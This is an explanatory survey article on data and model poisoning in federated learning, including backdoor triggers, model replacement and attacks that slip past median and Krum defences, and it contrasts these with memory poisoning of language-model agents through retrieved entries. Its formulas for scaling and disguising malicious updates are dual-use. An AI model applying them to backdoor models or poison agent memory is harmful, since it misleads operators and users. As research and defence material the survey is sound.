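# Poisoning in Federated Learning, and Why Poisoning an Agent's Memory Is a Different Problem

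## How federated learning updates a model and how an agent updates its memory

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with the many participants who hold them. Each participant, called a client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends a server only the resulting change to the model's parameters, the numbers that determine what the model computes. The server combines these changes into one shared model and sends it out again. Researchers at Google introduced the method in 2016 with mobile phones in mind. The server does not control the clients, and some of them may send harmful changes. Sending such changes is called poisoning, and researchers have published many papers on it since 2017.

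AI agents have a weakness that looks related. An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as email or a calendar, to carry out tasks over several steps. Many agents have a memory that they write to during use and read from in later sessions. Anyone who gets malicious content into that memory can misdirect the agent long afterwards. Torra and Bras-Amorós (2026), in *Memory poisoning and secure multi-agent systems*, define memory poisoning as the deliberate modification of an agent's memory by another, malicious agent to do harm. They liken it to data and model poisoning in federated learning, but also call it "radically different".

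The one reason they give, in that same sentence, is that here the "memory is updated with malicious information". That alone doesn't separate the two problems, because a malicious client also updates a federated model with malicious information. Any radical difference must lie in how the two kinds of update work.

### One round of federated averaging

The standard algorithm is federated averaging, which McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, published together with the idea of federated learning itself. Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025), in *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*, still call it the most employed way of combining updates. Training runs in rounds, and Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, divide a round into five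 steps:

1. The server selects a random set of clients, $S_t$, from those available. A phone usually counts as available only while it is idle, plugged in and on unmetered wi-fi.
2. The selected clients download the current parameters, $w_t$, and a training program.
3. Each client trains. Client $k$ splits its $n_k$ examples into batches and goes through all of them a fixed number of times. After each batch $b$ it adjusts its copy of the parameters by $w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla \ell(w; b)$. Here $\ell$ is the loss, a measure of the model's error on the batch; $\nabla \ell$ is the gradient, the direction in which that error grows fastest; and $\eta$ is the step size. The client ends with its own version of the model, $w_{t+1}^k$.
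4. The server collects the results and averages them, and a client with more examples gets more weight.
5. The average becomes the new shared model, and the next round starts from it.

With $n$ for the number of examples that the selected clients hold in total, the averaging step is

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k .$$

It is often easier to think in terms of changes. If $\Delta_k = w_{t+1}^k - w_t$ is the update of client $k$, then, because the weights add up to one, the same formula reads

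$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n}\, \Delta_k .$$

A formula that turns many updates into one is an aggregation rule. The weighted average is the simplest in common use.

McMahan and colleagues tested whether averaging the parameters of neural networks gives a useful model. They trained two networks to recognise handwritten digits, each on a separate set of 600 images. The average was a bad model when the networks started from different random parameters, but when they started from the same ones, it had a much lower loss on the full training set than either network alone. Federated averaging depends on that common starting point, which it gets by sending every client the same $w_t$ at the start of the round.

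Suppose a model has a single parameter, currently 4.0, and ten clients with the same number of examples, so that each has a weight of one tenth. Nine of them are honest and send updates of 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1 and 1.2. These updates differ slightly because the clients' data differ, just as people type different things on their phones and hospitals treat different patients. Such data are called heterogeneous, and McMahan and colleagues treat them as normal in federated learning. The nine updates add up to 9.0. If the tenth client also sends 1.0, the average is 1.0 and the parameter moves to 5.0.

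Suppose instead that the tenth client sends any number $x$ it chooses. The average is then $(9.0 + x)/10$. If $x = -10$, the average is $-0.1$ and the parameter falls to 3.9, even though nine of the ten clients found it should rise by about 1. In general, a client that wants the average to equal $a$ has to send $10a - 9$. It won't know the honest updates sum to exactly 9, but it has the current model and usually some data, so it can train honestly once and guess. The averaging formula doesn't limit how far one client can move the result. To avoid standing out, the tenth client could send 0.8, which is within the range of the honest updates, but this would shift the average only to 0.98.

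An attacker can also manipulate the weight its update gets in the average. The server never sees the clients' examples, so it cannot count them. If it relies on the number each client reports, a tenth client can claim as many examples as the other nine combined and get a weight of one half. An update of $-1.0$ then cancels the others' average of $+1.0$.

### False updates, and how much of them the server sees

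Clients in federated learning don't have to trust one another. *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021) gives Android users and competing banks as examples, and describes this lack of required trust as both a main attraction of the method and what makes poisoning possible.

An attacker who controls a client can corrupt either its training data or the update it sends. Data poisoning changes the data, for instance by swapping labels, but leaves the training procedure alone. In the example, a client with systematically wrong labels might produce an update of $-1.0$, which would lower the average to 0.8. Model poisoning changes the update directly before the client sends it, so the attacker can simply set it to $-10$. Some attacks do both, and *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark study of federated attacks and defences, classifies these separately as hybrid attacks.

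Attacks also differ in purpose. An untargeted attack tries to make the model less accurate in general. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that shows only on inputs the attacker has chosen, while the model works normally on everything else. Avent and colleagues illustrate it with an image classifier that has learned to label green cars as birds whenever a small visual mark, the trigger, appears in the picture. A variant needs no mark: the classifier calls every green car a bird, and the attacker only has to wait for one to come along. The border between the two purposes is not sharp, since a backdoor tied to a feature that every input happens to have will ruin the model's accuracy in general. (The one-parameter model above is too simple to hold a backdoor, which needs parameters that matter for some inputs and hardly at all for others.)

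In distributed computing, a Byzantine fault is one that can make a machine output anything. A Byzantine client in federated learning is one that may send any update, through malice or a defect. This assumption is deliberately pessimistic, so a defence that holds against Byzantine clients doesn't depend on knowing the attacker's goal. It also covers data poisoning, because corrupted data can do harm only through the update the client sends.

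How much of this the server can observe depends on the system. It never sees the clients' data or their training. In plain federated averaging it receives each update separately, and could notice a $-10$ among numbers close to 1. But an update can reveal something about the data behind it, so many deployments use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the updates. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) explains that this guarantee applies to an "honest-but-curious" server, one that follows the protocol but would study whatever it receives. In the example, such a server would learn only that the ten updates sum to $-1.0$. It could not tell whether one client sent $-10$ and the others sent numbers close to 1, or all ten sent $-0.1$.

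Avent and colleagues distinguish cross-device learning, in which the clients are phones or similar devices, from cross-silo learning, in which the clients are typically 2 to 100 organisations. A cross-device system draws 50 to 5,000 devices per round from a population of a million or more. It uses no client identifiers, and any one device will probably take part only once, so the server cannot build a record of which clients behaved well. In a cross-silo system, the server can identify the clients, and most of them join every round. This makes them easier to hold to account, but it also gives a dishonest client many attempts and a large weight in each. Avent and colleagues note that a single malicious client may have an insignificant effect in a cross-device system but an enormous one in a cross-silo system.

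Both kinds are in use. Google has used federated learning to train models for next-word prediction and emoji suggestion in Gboard, its Android keyboard, and Apple has used it for speech recognition in Siri and for its QuickType keyboard. Hospitals have jointly trained models on medical records, and banks have done so on fraud data. WeBank in China has used the method for the credit rating of small businesses, according to Zhang and colleagues. Taiwan's health ministry announced a national federated learning centre in January 2026 after a trial with 16 major hospitals, according to NVIDIA, which makes federated learning software.

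*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google has changed what phones send in its Gboard system. In the old system, phones computed gradients and uploaded them under secure aggregation. Training one Japanese language model took 3,000 rounds over 38 days, with 6,500 phones per round. If all updates are weighted equally, one phone's update in a group of that size would need an error of 6,500 to shift the average as far as an error of 10 does among ten clients. In the new system, each phone encrypts its training data and uploads it once. Training then runs on Google's servers inside trusted execution environments, which are hardware enclaves that shield data and code even from the company operating the machines. Only published programs may process the data, and the operator sees only what those programs release.

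A phone that computes no gradient cannot poison the model directly by falsifying one, but it can still upload false data. Whether the design still counts as federated learning depends on the definition. The original definition required raw data to stay on the device. Daly, Eichner and colleagues had proposed a broader one in 2024, based on clients' control over their data and over the programs that may use it.

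In federated learning, users don't see predictions from the intermediate models sent to phones during training. When training ends, engineers evaluate the candidate models and pick one. They check it manually, compare it with its predecessor in live use on some devices, and release it in a gradual rollout that they can reverse. Days or weeks may pass before a client's false update affects a user.

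### How an agent writes and reads its memory

*MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark by Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, provides a notation for agent memory. An agent works through a series of sessions, with one task in each. Session $t$ starts with a user's request, $x_t$. The agent then takes a series of actions, such as opening a document or querying a calendar, and each action returns an observation, such as the document's text or a list of appointments. The session ends with a final response. The trajectory $\tau_t$ is the full record of the request, actions, observations and response.

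Let $M_t$ be the contents of the memory after session $t$, with an empty store at the outset. Once a session is over, the memory system performs a write:

$$M_t = U(M_{t-1}, \tau_t).$$

Before a session begins, it performs a read:

$$c_t = \rho(M_{t-1}, x_t).$$

The result, $c_t$, is text that the system places next to the user's request before the language model starts to reason. The model's parameters stay the same throughout, and only its input text changes from one session to the next.

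Yang and colleagues deliberately leave $U$ and $ρ$ unspecified because real systems differ widely. Of the five they test, Mem0 extracts individual facts from a session, A-MEM writes notes and links them to one another, and Graphiti builds a graph of entities and their relations. Letta arranges its memory in a hierarchy, and Memora links general knowledge to records of particular events. A write may therefore add new items, merge old ones or reword them. It also draws on the observations, which can include text by people unknown to both the user and the agent.

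Torra and Bras-Amorós divide memory by kind. Factual memory, which they call semantic, holds knowledge about a subject or the world. Experience memory, which they call episodic, holds past interactions and what the agent learned from them. Procedural memory holds knowledge of how to carry out an action. They also list short-term memory, which covers the current conversation and whose items may later move into experience memory. They define memory poisoning more broadly than *MemoryDojo* in one respect, because they include changes to a neural network's weights when those weights hold the agent's knowledge. In that case, the attack targets the same object as in federated learning. The five systems in *MemoryDojo* all store their contents outside the language model.

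The most common way to read from memory is top-$k$ retrieval. When the system stores an entry, an embedding model turns the text into a vector, a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. When a new task arrives, the system computes a vector for the task, scores every entry by how similar its vector is to the task's, and passes on the $k$ highest-scoring entries.

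Suppose an office assistant has four entries in its store when the user writes, "Book a table for Friday's team dinner." The scores here are invented, on a scale where 1 means identical in direction:

- "Two members of the team are vegetarian." A fact; score 0.71.
- "In March the team found the restaurant by the station too loud." An experience; score 0.64.
- "To file expenses, export the receipts as one PDF and attach it to the form." A procedure; score 0.22.
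- "The user prefers morning trains." A fact; score 0.15.

With $k = 2$, the first two texts go into the model's context word for word, and the agent looks for a quiet restaurant with vegetarian dishes. The other two have no effect on this session. Afterwards, the write operation processes the trajectory and might add an entry such as "The team had its June dinner at the Lebanese place on Mill Street", which becomes a candidate for retrieval the next time somebody asks for a restaurant. New entries have no trial period, so this one can affect the very next session if the new task is similar enough to retrieve it.

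The two loops compare as follows.

| | Federated averaging | Agent memory |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | The parameters of one shared model, from $w_t$ to $w_{t+1}$ | A store of entries, from $M_{t-1}$ to $M_t$; the language model's parameters stay fixed |
| Who submits | The clients selected for the round, with one update each | The agent, through the record of its session, which includes text that its tools returned |
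| Who combines | The server, by a weighted average of all updates | The memory system: $U$ writes or rewrites entries, and $ρ$ later selects a few of them for a task |
| When it takes effect | In training, from the next round; for users, after evaluation and rollout | In the first later session whose task retrieves the entry |

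## Data poisoning: corrupting what a client trains on

A client that poisons its data still follows the normal training procedure, and that procedure turns the false examples into a harmful update. An image classifier is a convenient example. For each picture it computes a score $z_c$ for every class $c$ and converts the scores into probabilities $p_c$ that add up to one. Let $y_c$ be 1 for the class on the picture's label and 0 for every other class. With the usual loss for such models, called cross-entropy, the gradient for each score is

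$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_c} = p_c - y_c ,$$

and training moves the score in the opposite direction. Suppose the model gives a photo of a dog a probability of 0.7 for "dog" and 0.2 for "cat". If the label is "dog", the two gradients are $-0.3$ and $+0.2$, so training raises the dog score and lowers the cat score. If the client has changed the label to "cat", they become $+0.7$ and $-0.8$. Training now does the reverse, and pushes harder, because the model's answer is further from the label. Over many pictures and batches, these pushes add up to an update that makes the shared model worse at recognising dogs.

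This attack is weaker than writing the update directly because $p_c - y_c$ always lies between $-1$ and 1, so no choice of label can produce an arbitrarily strong push. In the earlier example with ten clients, an attacker that wrote its own update could send $-10$, while one that used wrong labels ended up near $-1$. The server then averages the poisoned update with honest ones, and honest clients correct much of the error in later rounds of training.

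Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, measured the difference on a next-word predictor. Their clients were about 80,000 Reddit users, of whom 100 took part in each round. The attacker wanted the model to complete a certain sentence with a chosen word. To make it do so half the time, the attacker needed 400 malicious clients with poisoned data alone, but only 8 with updates enlarged to survive the averaging. If the server picks clients at random, it picks one of 8 malicious clients about once every hundred rounds on average, and one of 400 about once every two rounds.

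Data poisoning still has practical advantages. The attacker doesn't have to tamper with the training software or know anything about the model. The survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) notes that the false labels don't have to look plausible, because the server cannot see the client's data.

### Label flipping

In label flipping, a client relabels all its examples of one class (the source) as another (the target). Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*, tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photos in ten classes. They split the 50,000 training images at random among 50 clients, so each had about 100 dogs. Five clients took part in each of 200 rounds. Malicious clients relabelled all their dogs as cats and otherwise trained normally. The table shows how far the model's recall for dogs (the percentage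 of dogs in the test set that it recognises) fell.

| Malicious clients | 2% | 4% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of dog recall, in points | 0 | 3.2 | 7.9 | 25.4 | 49.5 | 69.2 | 69.2 |

At 40% the model recognised no dogs at all, even though honest clients still outnumbered malicious ones by three to two. A majority of correct labels isn't enough when two classes look alike. Consider pictures of a certain appearance, of which a share $d$ are really dogs and a share $c$ are really cats. If a fraction $m$ of clients flip their dogs, a model trained on all the data together finds the label "dog" on $(1-m)d$ of these pictures and the label "cat" on $c + md$. It will keep answering "dog" only if

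$$(1-2m)\,d > c .$$

Among such pictures, dogs must be 1.25 times as common as cats when $m = 0.1$, and five times as common when $m = 0.4$. Chance makes things worse in a small round. If 20 of 50 clients are malicious and the server draws five at random, the malicious ones form a majority in about three rounds out of ten. This rough calculation explains why serious damage begins when $m$ is well below one half, though it doesn't predict a recall of exactly zero.

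The damage stayed largely within the dog and cat classes. In a comparison with 10% malicious clients, dog recall fell by 6.1 points (the paper gives 7.9 elsewhere for the same setting), cat recall rose by 3.0, and recall for the other eight classes together changed by less than 0.2. Even when dog recall had dropped to zero, overall accuracy had fallen only from 78.3% to 74.4%, so a server that monitors overall accuracy alone could easily miss the damage.

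It is hard to predict which classes are most vulnerable. *A Survey on Vulnerability of Federated Learning* (2023) describes an attack based on the intuition that two classes are easier to swap if the model represents them similarly. However, how often a clean model confuses two classes is evidently a poor guide to the damage from swapping them. Tolpegin and colleagues found that flipping aeroplanes to birds did more damage than flipping dogs to cats in most settings, although the clean model mistook 200 test dogs for cats and only 16 aeroplanes for birds.

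Timing made a large difference. When malicious clients took part only before round 75, dog recall dropped and then recovered, and the final model was about as good as a clean one. When they took part only from round 75 onwards, final dog recall averaged 57.5% if the last round included at least one malicious client and 73.1% if it included none. An attacker can improve its odds of taking part by keeping its devices plugged in and online when honest users are carrying theirs around. With at least 10% of clients malicious, making them more available in the late rounds could lower the attacked class's recall by more than 20 points.

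These timing results depend on each round having few clients. In a round of five, each client supplies a fifth of the average, but one phone among the 6,500 per round in Google's Japanese keyboard training could hardly decide the outcome of the last round. Distributing the images randomly among clients is also unrealistic, because honest clients' data normally differs much more.

### Triggers, whole and split

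Label flipping causes errors on ordinary inputs, so anyone who tests the model on dogs will notice. A trigger backdoor avoids this. The client adds a mark, such as a small pattern of pixels in a corner, to some of its training images and gives them all the target label. These images come from different classes and have little in common except the mark, so the mark best predicts the label and the model learns to use it. The client leaves its other images unchanged, so the model also learns to answer normally when the mark is absent. Bagdasaryan and colleagues put the mark on 5 images in each batch of 64.

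They also used natural features as triggers, such as green paint or racing stripes on a car. In these tests one malicious client took part in a single round. It failed to plant the backdoor by poisoning only its data, but when it also enlarged its update, the model gave the chosen answer almost 100% of the time immediately afterwards. An attacker who can only poison data therefore has to take part often.

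*DBA*, short for distributed backdoor attack (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2020), divided one trigger among several clients. In its test with handwritten digits, the trigger was four small rectangles. Each of four malicious clients added one rectangle to some of its images and labelled them with the target digit. No client trained on the complete trigger, but the attacker used it on the shared model. A plausible explanation is that each rectangle adds a little to the target's score, and only the sum is large enough to change the answer. In one example from the paper, the model still classified a "4" correctly with any single rectangle added, but classified it as a 2 with all four.

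The split trigger did especially well against FoolsGold, a defence that reduces the weight of clients whose updates stay similar to one another. By round 30 it succeeded on 91.55% of test images, compared with 2.91% for a centralised attacker who used the whole trigger. FoolsGold did reduce the weights of the four attacking clients, whose updates were similar because they all aimed at the same digit. Xie and colleagues explain that the four reduced weights could still add up to more than the centralised attacker's weight. Some of the advantage may therefore come from having more clients rather than from splitting the trigger. The attackers also took part in every round of ten clients and made ten passes through their data, compared with one for honest clients, though with half the step size. They did not enlarge their updates in this test, but they had more control than data poisoning strictly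 allows.

### Rare inputs

Some backdoors need no mark because they use inputs that hardly any honest client has. *Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020) calls them edge-case backdoors. It defines a set of examples as $p$-edge-case if every input $x$ in the set satisfies $P_X(x) \le p$, where $P_X$ is the distribution of the inputs and $p$ is small but greater than zero. It excludes inputs with zero probability because these are easier to detect.

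Their main example uses photos of Southwest Airlines planes, which CIFAR-10 doesn't contain. Malicious clients label the planes "truck", mix them with ordinary CIFAR-10 images and train as usual. The backdoor is weak if the mixture contains too few planes or only planes. Other versions used sevens from Swedish church records, labelled as ones, and positive tweets about the film director Yorgos Lanthimos, labelled as negative. Wang and colleagues report that their attacks succeeded across five tasks with 0.5% to 1% of clients malicious, although some of those attacks also manipulate the update. For comparison, flipping the labels of dogs had no measurable effect with 2% of clients malicious.

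The reason is that no honest data contradict the false label. When 10% of clients flip the labels on their dog images, there are still nine correctly labelled dogs for every false one, and training on those raises the dog score again. Honest clients have no Southwest planes to correct the model in the same way. They do have other aeroplanes, which teach the model what aeroplanes generally look like, so it has to store the false label as an exception. This fits another of the paper's results, that the backdoor was easier to plant in networks with more parameters.

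Wang and colleagues tested the explanation by giving honest clients some of the rare examples with correct labels. In all five tasks, the attack weakened as honest clients held a larger share of these examples, though it was still fairly strong when they held half. Ziteng Sun and colleagues also let honest clients hold correctly labelled examples of the attacked task in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019). They found that, without defences, the attack's performance depended largely on the fraction of malicious clients. Giving honest clients more correctly labelled examples would therefore help, but the server's operator can't request examples of a case they haven't anticipated.

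The server could reject unusual updates instead. Krum, an aggregation rule that keeps only the update closest to the others, stopped the version of the attack that only changes data, since training on mislabelled planes usually produces a large update. Wang and colleagues then gave correctly labelled Southwest planes to ten honest clients. Krum never selected those clients either, so it also excluded data that could have corrected the error.

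Testing the finished model will reveal the backdoor only if the test set includes such planes. A systematic search is difficult too. Wang and colleagues prove that deciding whether a common type of neural network agrees with a reference function on all inputs is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. A particular backdoor may still be easy to find.

### Generated training data

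Attackers can also use a model to generate false examples. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, trains two networks against each other. A generator produces images from random noise, and a discriminator learns to distinguish them from real ones. PoisonGAN, an early attack of this kind, does not require access to clients' data, according to *A Survey on Vulnerability of Federated Learning*. The server never sees the generated images, so it matters little whether they look realistic to a person. They are useful to an attacker if the resulting update does harm and still resembles an honest one.

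*PoiCGAN* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) uses a GAN to automate label flipping. The discriminator judges each image together with a label, and the attacker trains it to treat real source-class images with the target label as genuine. The generator learns to produce images that the discriminator accepts, so when the attacker requests the target class, the generator produces images that look like the source class. A malicious client can make any number of mislabelled images from a small number of real ones.

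Liu and colleagues report an attack success rate 83.97% higher on average than that of earlier attacks, with a loss of less than 8.87% in accuracy on the main task. Their conditions strongly favoured the attacker. Eight of the 20 clients were malicious, the server drew ten clients per round, and the malicious clients trained only on poisoned data from round 50 to round 200. In tests by Tolpegin and colleagues with the same 40% malicious share, plain label flipping was enough to stop the model recognising a whole class. The three industrial image sets were small, with 1,260 to 3,920 training images. One has just 146 test images, including 20 of bird nests on power lines, so a single image would change the success rate by five percentage points if bird nests were the source class.

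In *PCDM*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) replace the GAN with a diffusion model, which learns to generate images by removing noise in steps. Their attack is untargeted and manipulates only the malicious clients' data. They argue that GAN images are too uniform, which can give the attack away. To get more variety, they add a random "poisoning vector" to the features from which the diffusion model builds each image. The vector's mean controls how far the images shift in a given direction, and its standard deviation controls how much they vary.

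They also use fewer and larger noise steps than usual. If each step replaces a tenth of an image's variance with noise, only $0.9^{48}$, or about 0.6%, of the original variance is left after 48 steps, whereas standard diffusion models take around 1,000 steps to reach nearly pure noise. This saves computing time on small devices, but it also makes the reverse process inaccurate, which leaves the generated images vague and more harmful, as the attacker wants.

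Sun and colleagues tested seven attacks against eleven defences on five data sets. They report that their own attack reduced accuracy more than the others while producing fewer statistical anomalies. They acknowledge that more harmful poisoned models usually differ more from honest ones, so the attacker must still trade damage against the risk of detection. Their mathematical analysis describes how the poisoning vector changes the generated images but does not bound how much accuracy the shared model will lose.

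## Model poisoning: manipulating the update itself

Under plain averaging, an attacker who writes the update directly can choose the average. In the earlier example, where nine honest updates add up to 9.0, the tenth client can turn an average of about 1 into −1 by sending −19. The parameter then falls from 4.0 to 3.0 instead of rising to about 5.0. The same calculation works for each of the millions of parameters in a real model, so a single client can set the entire shared model.

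### Model replacement

Bagdasaryan and colleagues built a backdoor attack on this calculation and called it model replacement. The attacker first trains a complete model, $X$, which does the normal task well and also contains the backdoor. It then works out which update will make the server arrive at $X$. The server in their version combines updates by

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{\eta}{n} \sum_{k \in S_t} \Delta_k .$$

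Here $n$ is the number of clients in the whole system, including those that sit out the round, and $\eta$ is a step size that the server applies (the clients have their own). When the server takes a plain average, $n/\eta$ is simply the number of clients in the round, which is 10 in the example. Setting $w_{t+1} = X$ and solving for the attacker's update gives

$$\Delta_{\text{mal}} = \frac{n}{\eta}\,(X - w_t) \; - \sum_{\text{honest } k} \Delta_k .$$

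With $X - w_t = -1$ this is $-10 - 9 = -19$, as before. The attacker can't see the honest updates of the current round, so Bagdasaryan and colleagues drop the last term and multiply $X - w_t$ by $n/\eta$. In the example the attacker would send −10, and the average would be −0.1, well short of −1. The shortcut works better late in training, when honest updates point in different directions and mostly cancel. If the nine honest updates added up to zero, sending −10 would make the average exactly −1.

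The scaling factor was 100 in both tests. The image task had 100 clients and $\eta = 1$, and the next-word task had about 80,000 clients and $\eta = 800$. An attacker who doesn't know the number of clients or $\eta$ can raise the factor from round to round and check whether the shared model has picked up the backdoor. The factor doesn't need to be exact. In the next-word test, factors below 100 still gave a strong backdoor, and larger ones did not ruin the model's normal accuracy.

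A single update could carry ten backdoors, each of which worked at least 90% of the time, while accuracy on the main task fell by less than 1%. On the image task, a model-poisoning attacker with 1% of the clients did as well as a data-poisoning attacker with 20%. On the next-word task, the gap may be wider than the 8 versus 400 clients given earlier. Those figures come from the paper's introduction, but its results section puts the share needed for data poisoning at 2.5%, or about 2,000 clients.

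An update enlarged a hundred times is conspicuous unless secure aggregation hides it. For servers that do inspect individual updates, Bagdasaryan and colleagues add a term to the loss that the attacker minimises in training:

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ano}} .$$

The first term is the error on a mixture of normal and backdoor examples. The second measures how unusual the model is by the measure the server's detector uses, such as distance from the current shared model. The weight $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between them. This version assumes that the attacker knows how the detector works. If the detector checks only the size of an update, the attacker can train on the first term alone and scale the resulting update by $S / \lVert X - w_t \rVert$, where $S$ is the largest size that passes.

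Some backdoors need a smaller update than others. Making the model complete "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious" took an update of size 53.3. Replacing "is" with the rarer word "tastes" reduced the size to 26.7, presumably because the model had less to unlearn.

*Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) describes model replacement as highly effective but less realistic than submitting backdoored updates over many rounds, because replacement assumes a more powerful attacker.

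### Alternating optimisation

In *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*, Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018) enlarge only the harmful part of the update. Their attacker controls one client in ten and wants the shared model to classify one picture of a sandal as a sneaker. In the simplest version, the attacker trains on that picture with the false label and multiplies the resulting update by ten. After three rounds, the shared model assigned the false label with high confidence. But testing each client's model separately would have exposed the attack, since the attacker's model never came within 10% of the shared model's accuracy.

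They therefore give the attacker two further aims, and it minimises

$$\lambda\,L(\text{target}) + L(\text{own data}) + \rho\,\lVert \Delta - \bar{\Delta}_{\text{prev}} \rVert .$$

The first term is the error on the sandal with its false label, enlarged by $\lambda$. The second keeps the model accurate on ordinary pictures. The third keeps the update close to $\bar{\Delta}_{\text{prev}}$, the other clients' average contribution in the previous round, which the attacker can work out by subtracting its own contribution from the change in the shared model. With this loss, the attacker passed the 10% accuracy check in 10 of 15 rounds.

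To pass in nearly all rounds, the attacker stops minimising the three terms together and alternates:

1. It trains on the target alone, multiplies the change by $\lambda$ and adds it to its model.
2. It then takes ten steps on the other two terms for every step it took on the target. This restores the model's accuracy and pulls the update back towards the honest ones.
3. It repeats both stages until the model satisfies all the aims.

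With the extra steps in the second stage, the update ended up about as far from the honest updates as they were from one another, and the model still learned the false label. Its confidence in that label reached 0.88 by round 4, or 1.0 if the attacker also used the previous round to predict what the honest clients would send. Data poisoning failed completely in the same set-up, even with 1,000 mislabelled copies of the sandal.

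Each group criticised the other's method. Bhagoji and colleagues object that model replacement is ineffective before the model has converged, because the honest updates don't yet cancel out. Bagdasaryan and colleagues reply that boosting makes the model forget the backdoor, so the attacker has to take part in every round. Which objection matters more depends on the system. An attacker who controls a phone that the server picks only once can't use an attack that takes several rounds, but one who controls a hospital in a cross-silo system takes part in every round and can start early.

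### Small shifts that outlier rejection lets through

A server can replace the average with a rule that is less sensitive to extreme values. It can take the median of each parameter, or a trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values before averaging. Another option is Krum, which keeps only the update closest to its neighbours. In the ten-client example, an update of −19 leaves the median at 1.0. The attacks in the rest of this section target servers that use such rules.

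Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, start from the fact that honest updates differ. They assume that the honest values of each parameter $j$ follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$. All malicious clients send the same value,

$$\mu_j + z\,\sigma_j ,$$

or the same distance below the mean, since the method works in either direction. The attacker wants the largest $z$ at which this value still looks like the middle of the group. It doesn't need to see the honest updates. It trains normally on the clients it controls and estimates $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ from their results, which works if their data are typical.

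Suppose there are 50 clients, of which 12 are malicious. A majority is 26, so the attacker needs 14 honest clients whose values happen to lie even further out than its own. That leaves 24 of the 38 honest clients on the near side. If $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below $z$ standard deviations, the condition is

$$\Phi(z) = \frac{50 - 26}{38} = 0.63, \qquad\text{so } z \approx 0.34 .$$

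When the 50 values are sorted, 24 honest ones come first, then the 12 malicious ones in places 25 to 36, then the other 14 honest ones. The median lies between places 25 and 26, which are both malicious, so the attacker has shifted the parameter by a third of a standard deviation, even though many honest clients sent more extreme values. The number of honest values beyond the malicious ones varies by chance, and when it is below 14, the median lands on an honest value a little closer to the mean. A more extreme malicious value would hardly move the median further and would be easier to spot.

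This calculation uses the formula in the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, which counts only honest clients in the denominator. The 2019 preprint by Baruch and colleagues divides by all 50 clients, which gives 0.72, or $z \approx 0.58$. The benchmark's formula fits the argument better, because the clients further out can only be honest ones.

A shift of 0.34 standard deviations is not much compared with ordinary noise. The median of 38 honest clients would miss the true mean by about 0.2 standard deviations in a typical round. But those errors go in random directions, so over 100 rounds they add up to only about 2 standard deviations, while the constant shift would add up to 34. The model won't drift that far, because honest clients start each round from the shifted model and pull it back. It settles where their correction balances the shift, which can be a much worse model. An attacker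 who stays within the spread of honest updates can therefore bias every round, and looking for outliers in any single round won't reveal it.

Krum is even easier to mislead because it compares whole updates. An honest update typically differs from the mean by about one standard deviation in every parameter, but the malicious one differs by only $z$ standard deviations. If a model has $d$ parameters with equal standard deviation $\sigma$, and honest clients deviate independently, two honest updates are about $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma\sqrt{d}$ apart. The malicious update is only about $\sqrt{1+z^2}\,\sigma\sqrt{d}$ from each of them. For any $z$ below 1, it is therefore closer to the honest updates than they are to one another, and it also has its own copies nearby.

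In tests on CIFAR-10 with 20% of clients malicious, accuracy fell by 66% under Krum, 45% under a trimmed mean and 28% under plain averaging. (These must be relative losses, since the clean model was only 59.6% accurate.) Both defences did worse than no defence, because plain averaging dilutes a small shift while Krum applies it in full. However, Baruch and colleagues used $z = 1$, about three times the maximum from the formula above. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026), which still uses the attack to test defences, sets $z = 1.5$.

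Their backdoor tests are better evidence that small shifts can work. The attacker trained a model with a backdoor and then forced every parameter into the range $\mu_j \pm 0.2\,\sigma_j$, well inside the limit. With 12 of 51 clients malicious and a trimmed mean on the server, a pixel pattern triggered the backdoor on all test digits and on 80.7% of CIFAR-10 photos. Accuracy on ordinary photos fell from 59.6% to 55.6%. Under plain averaging, the same backdoor worked on only 36.9% of digits and 7.3% of photos.

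### Reversing the direction of training

Rules such as the median come with proofs that the result stays within a certain distance of the honest mean. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Fall of Empires*, argue that distance is the wrong thing to bound. Training makes progress only if the combined update points broadly the same way as the true one. In mathematical terms, the inner product of the two must not be negative:

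$$\langle g, \operatorname{Agg}(\Delta_1, \dots, \Delta_n) \rangle \ge 0 ,$$

where $g$ is the expected honest update and $\operatorname{Agg}$ the aggregation rule. Late in training, honest updates become small on average, so an error well within the guaranteed distance can reverse the direction.

Their attack, inner product manipulation, has every malicious client send

$$-\varepsilon\,\bar{\Delta}, \qquad \varepsilon > 0 ,$$

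where $\bar{\Delta}$ is the mean of the honest updates. The attacker is assumed to know all of these. In a small example from the paper, three honest clients send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, with a mean of 0.1, and two malicious ones send −4 and −2. The median is −0.1, so the model moves the wrong way. The same attack would fail in the ten-client example, where every honest update is positive and the median always falls among them. It needs honest clients who disagree about the direction.

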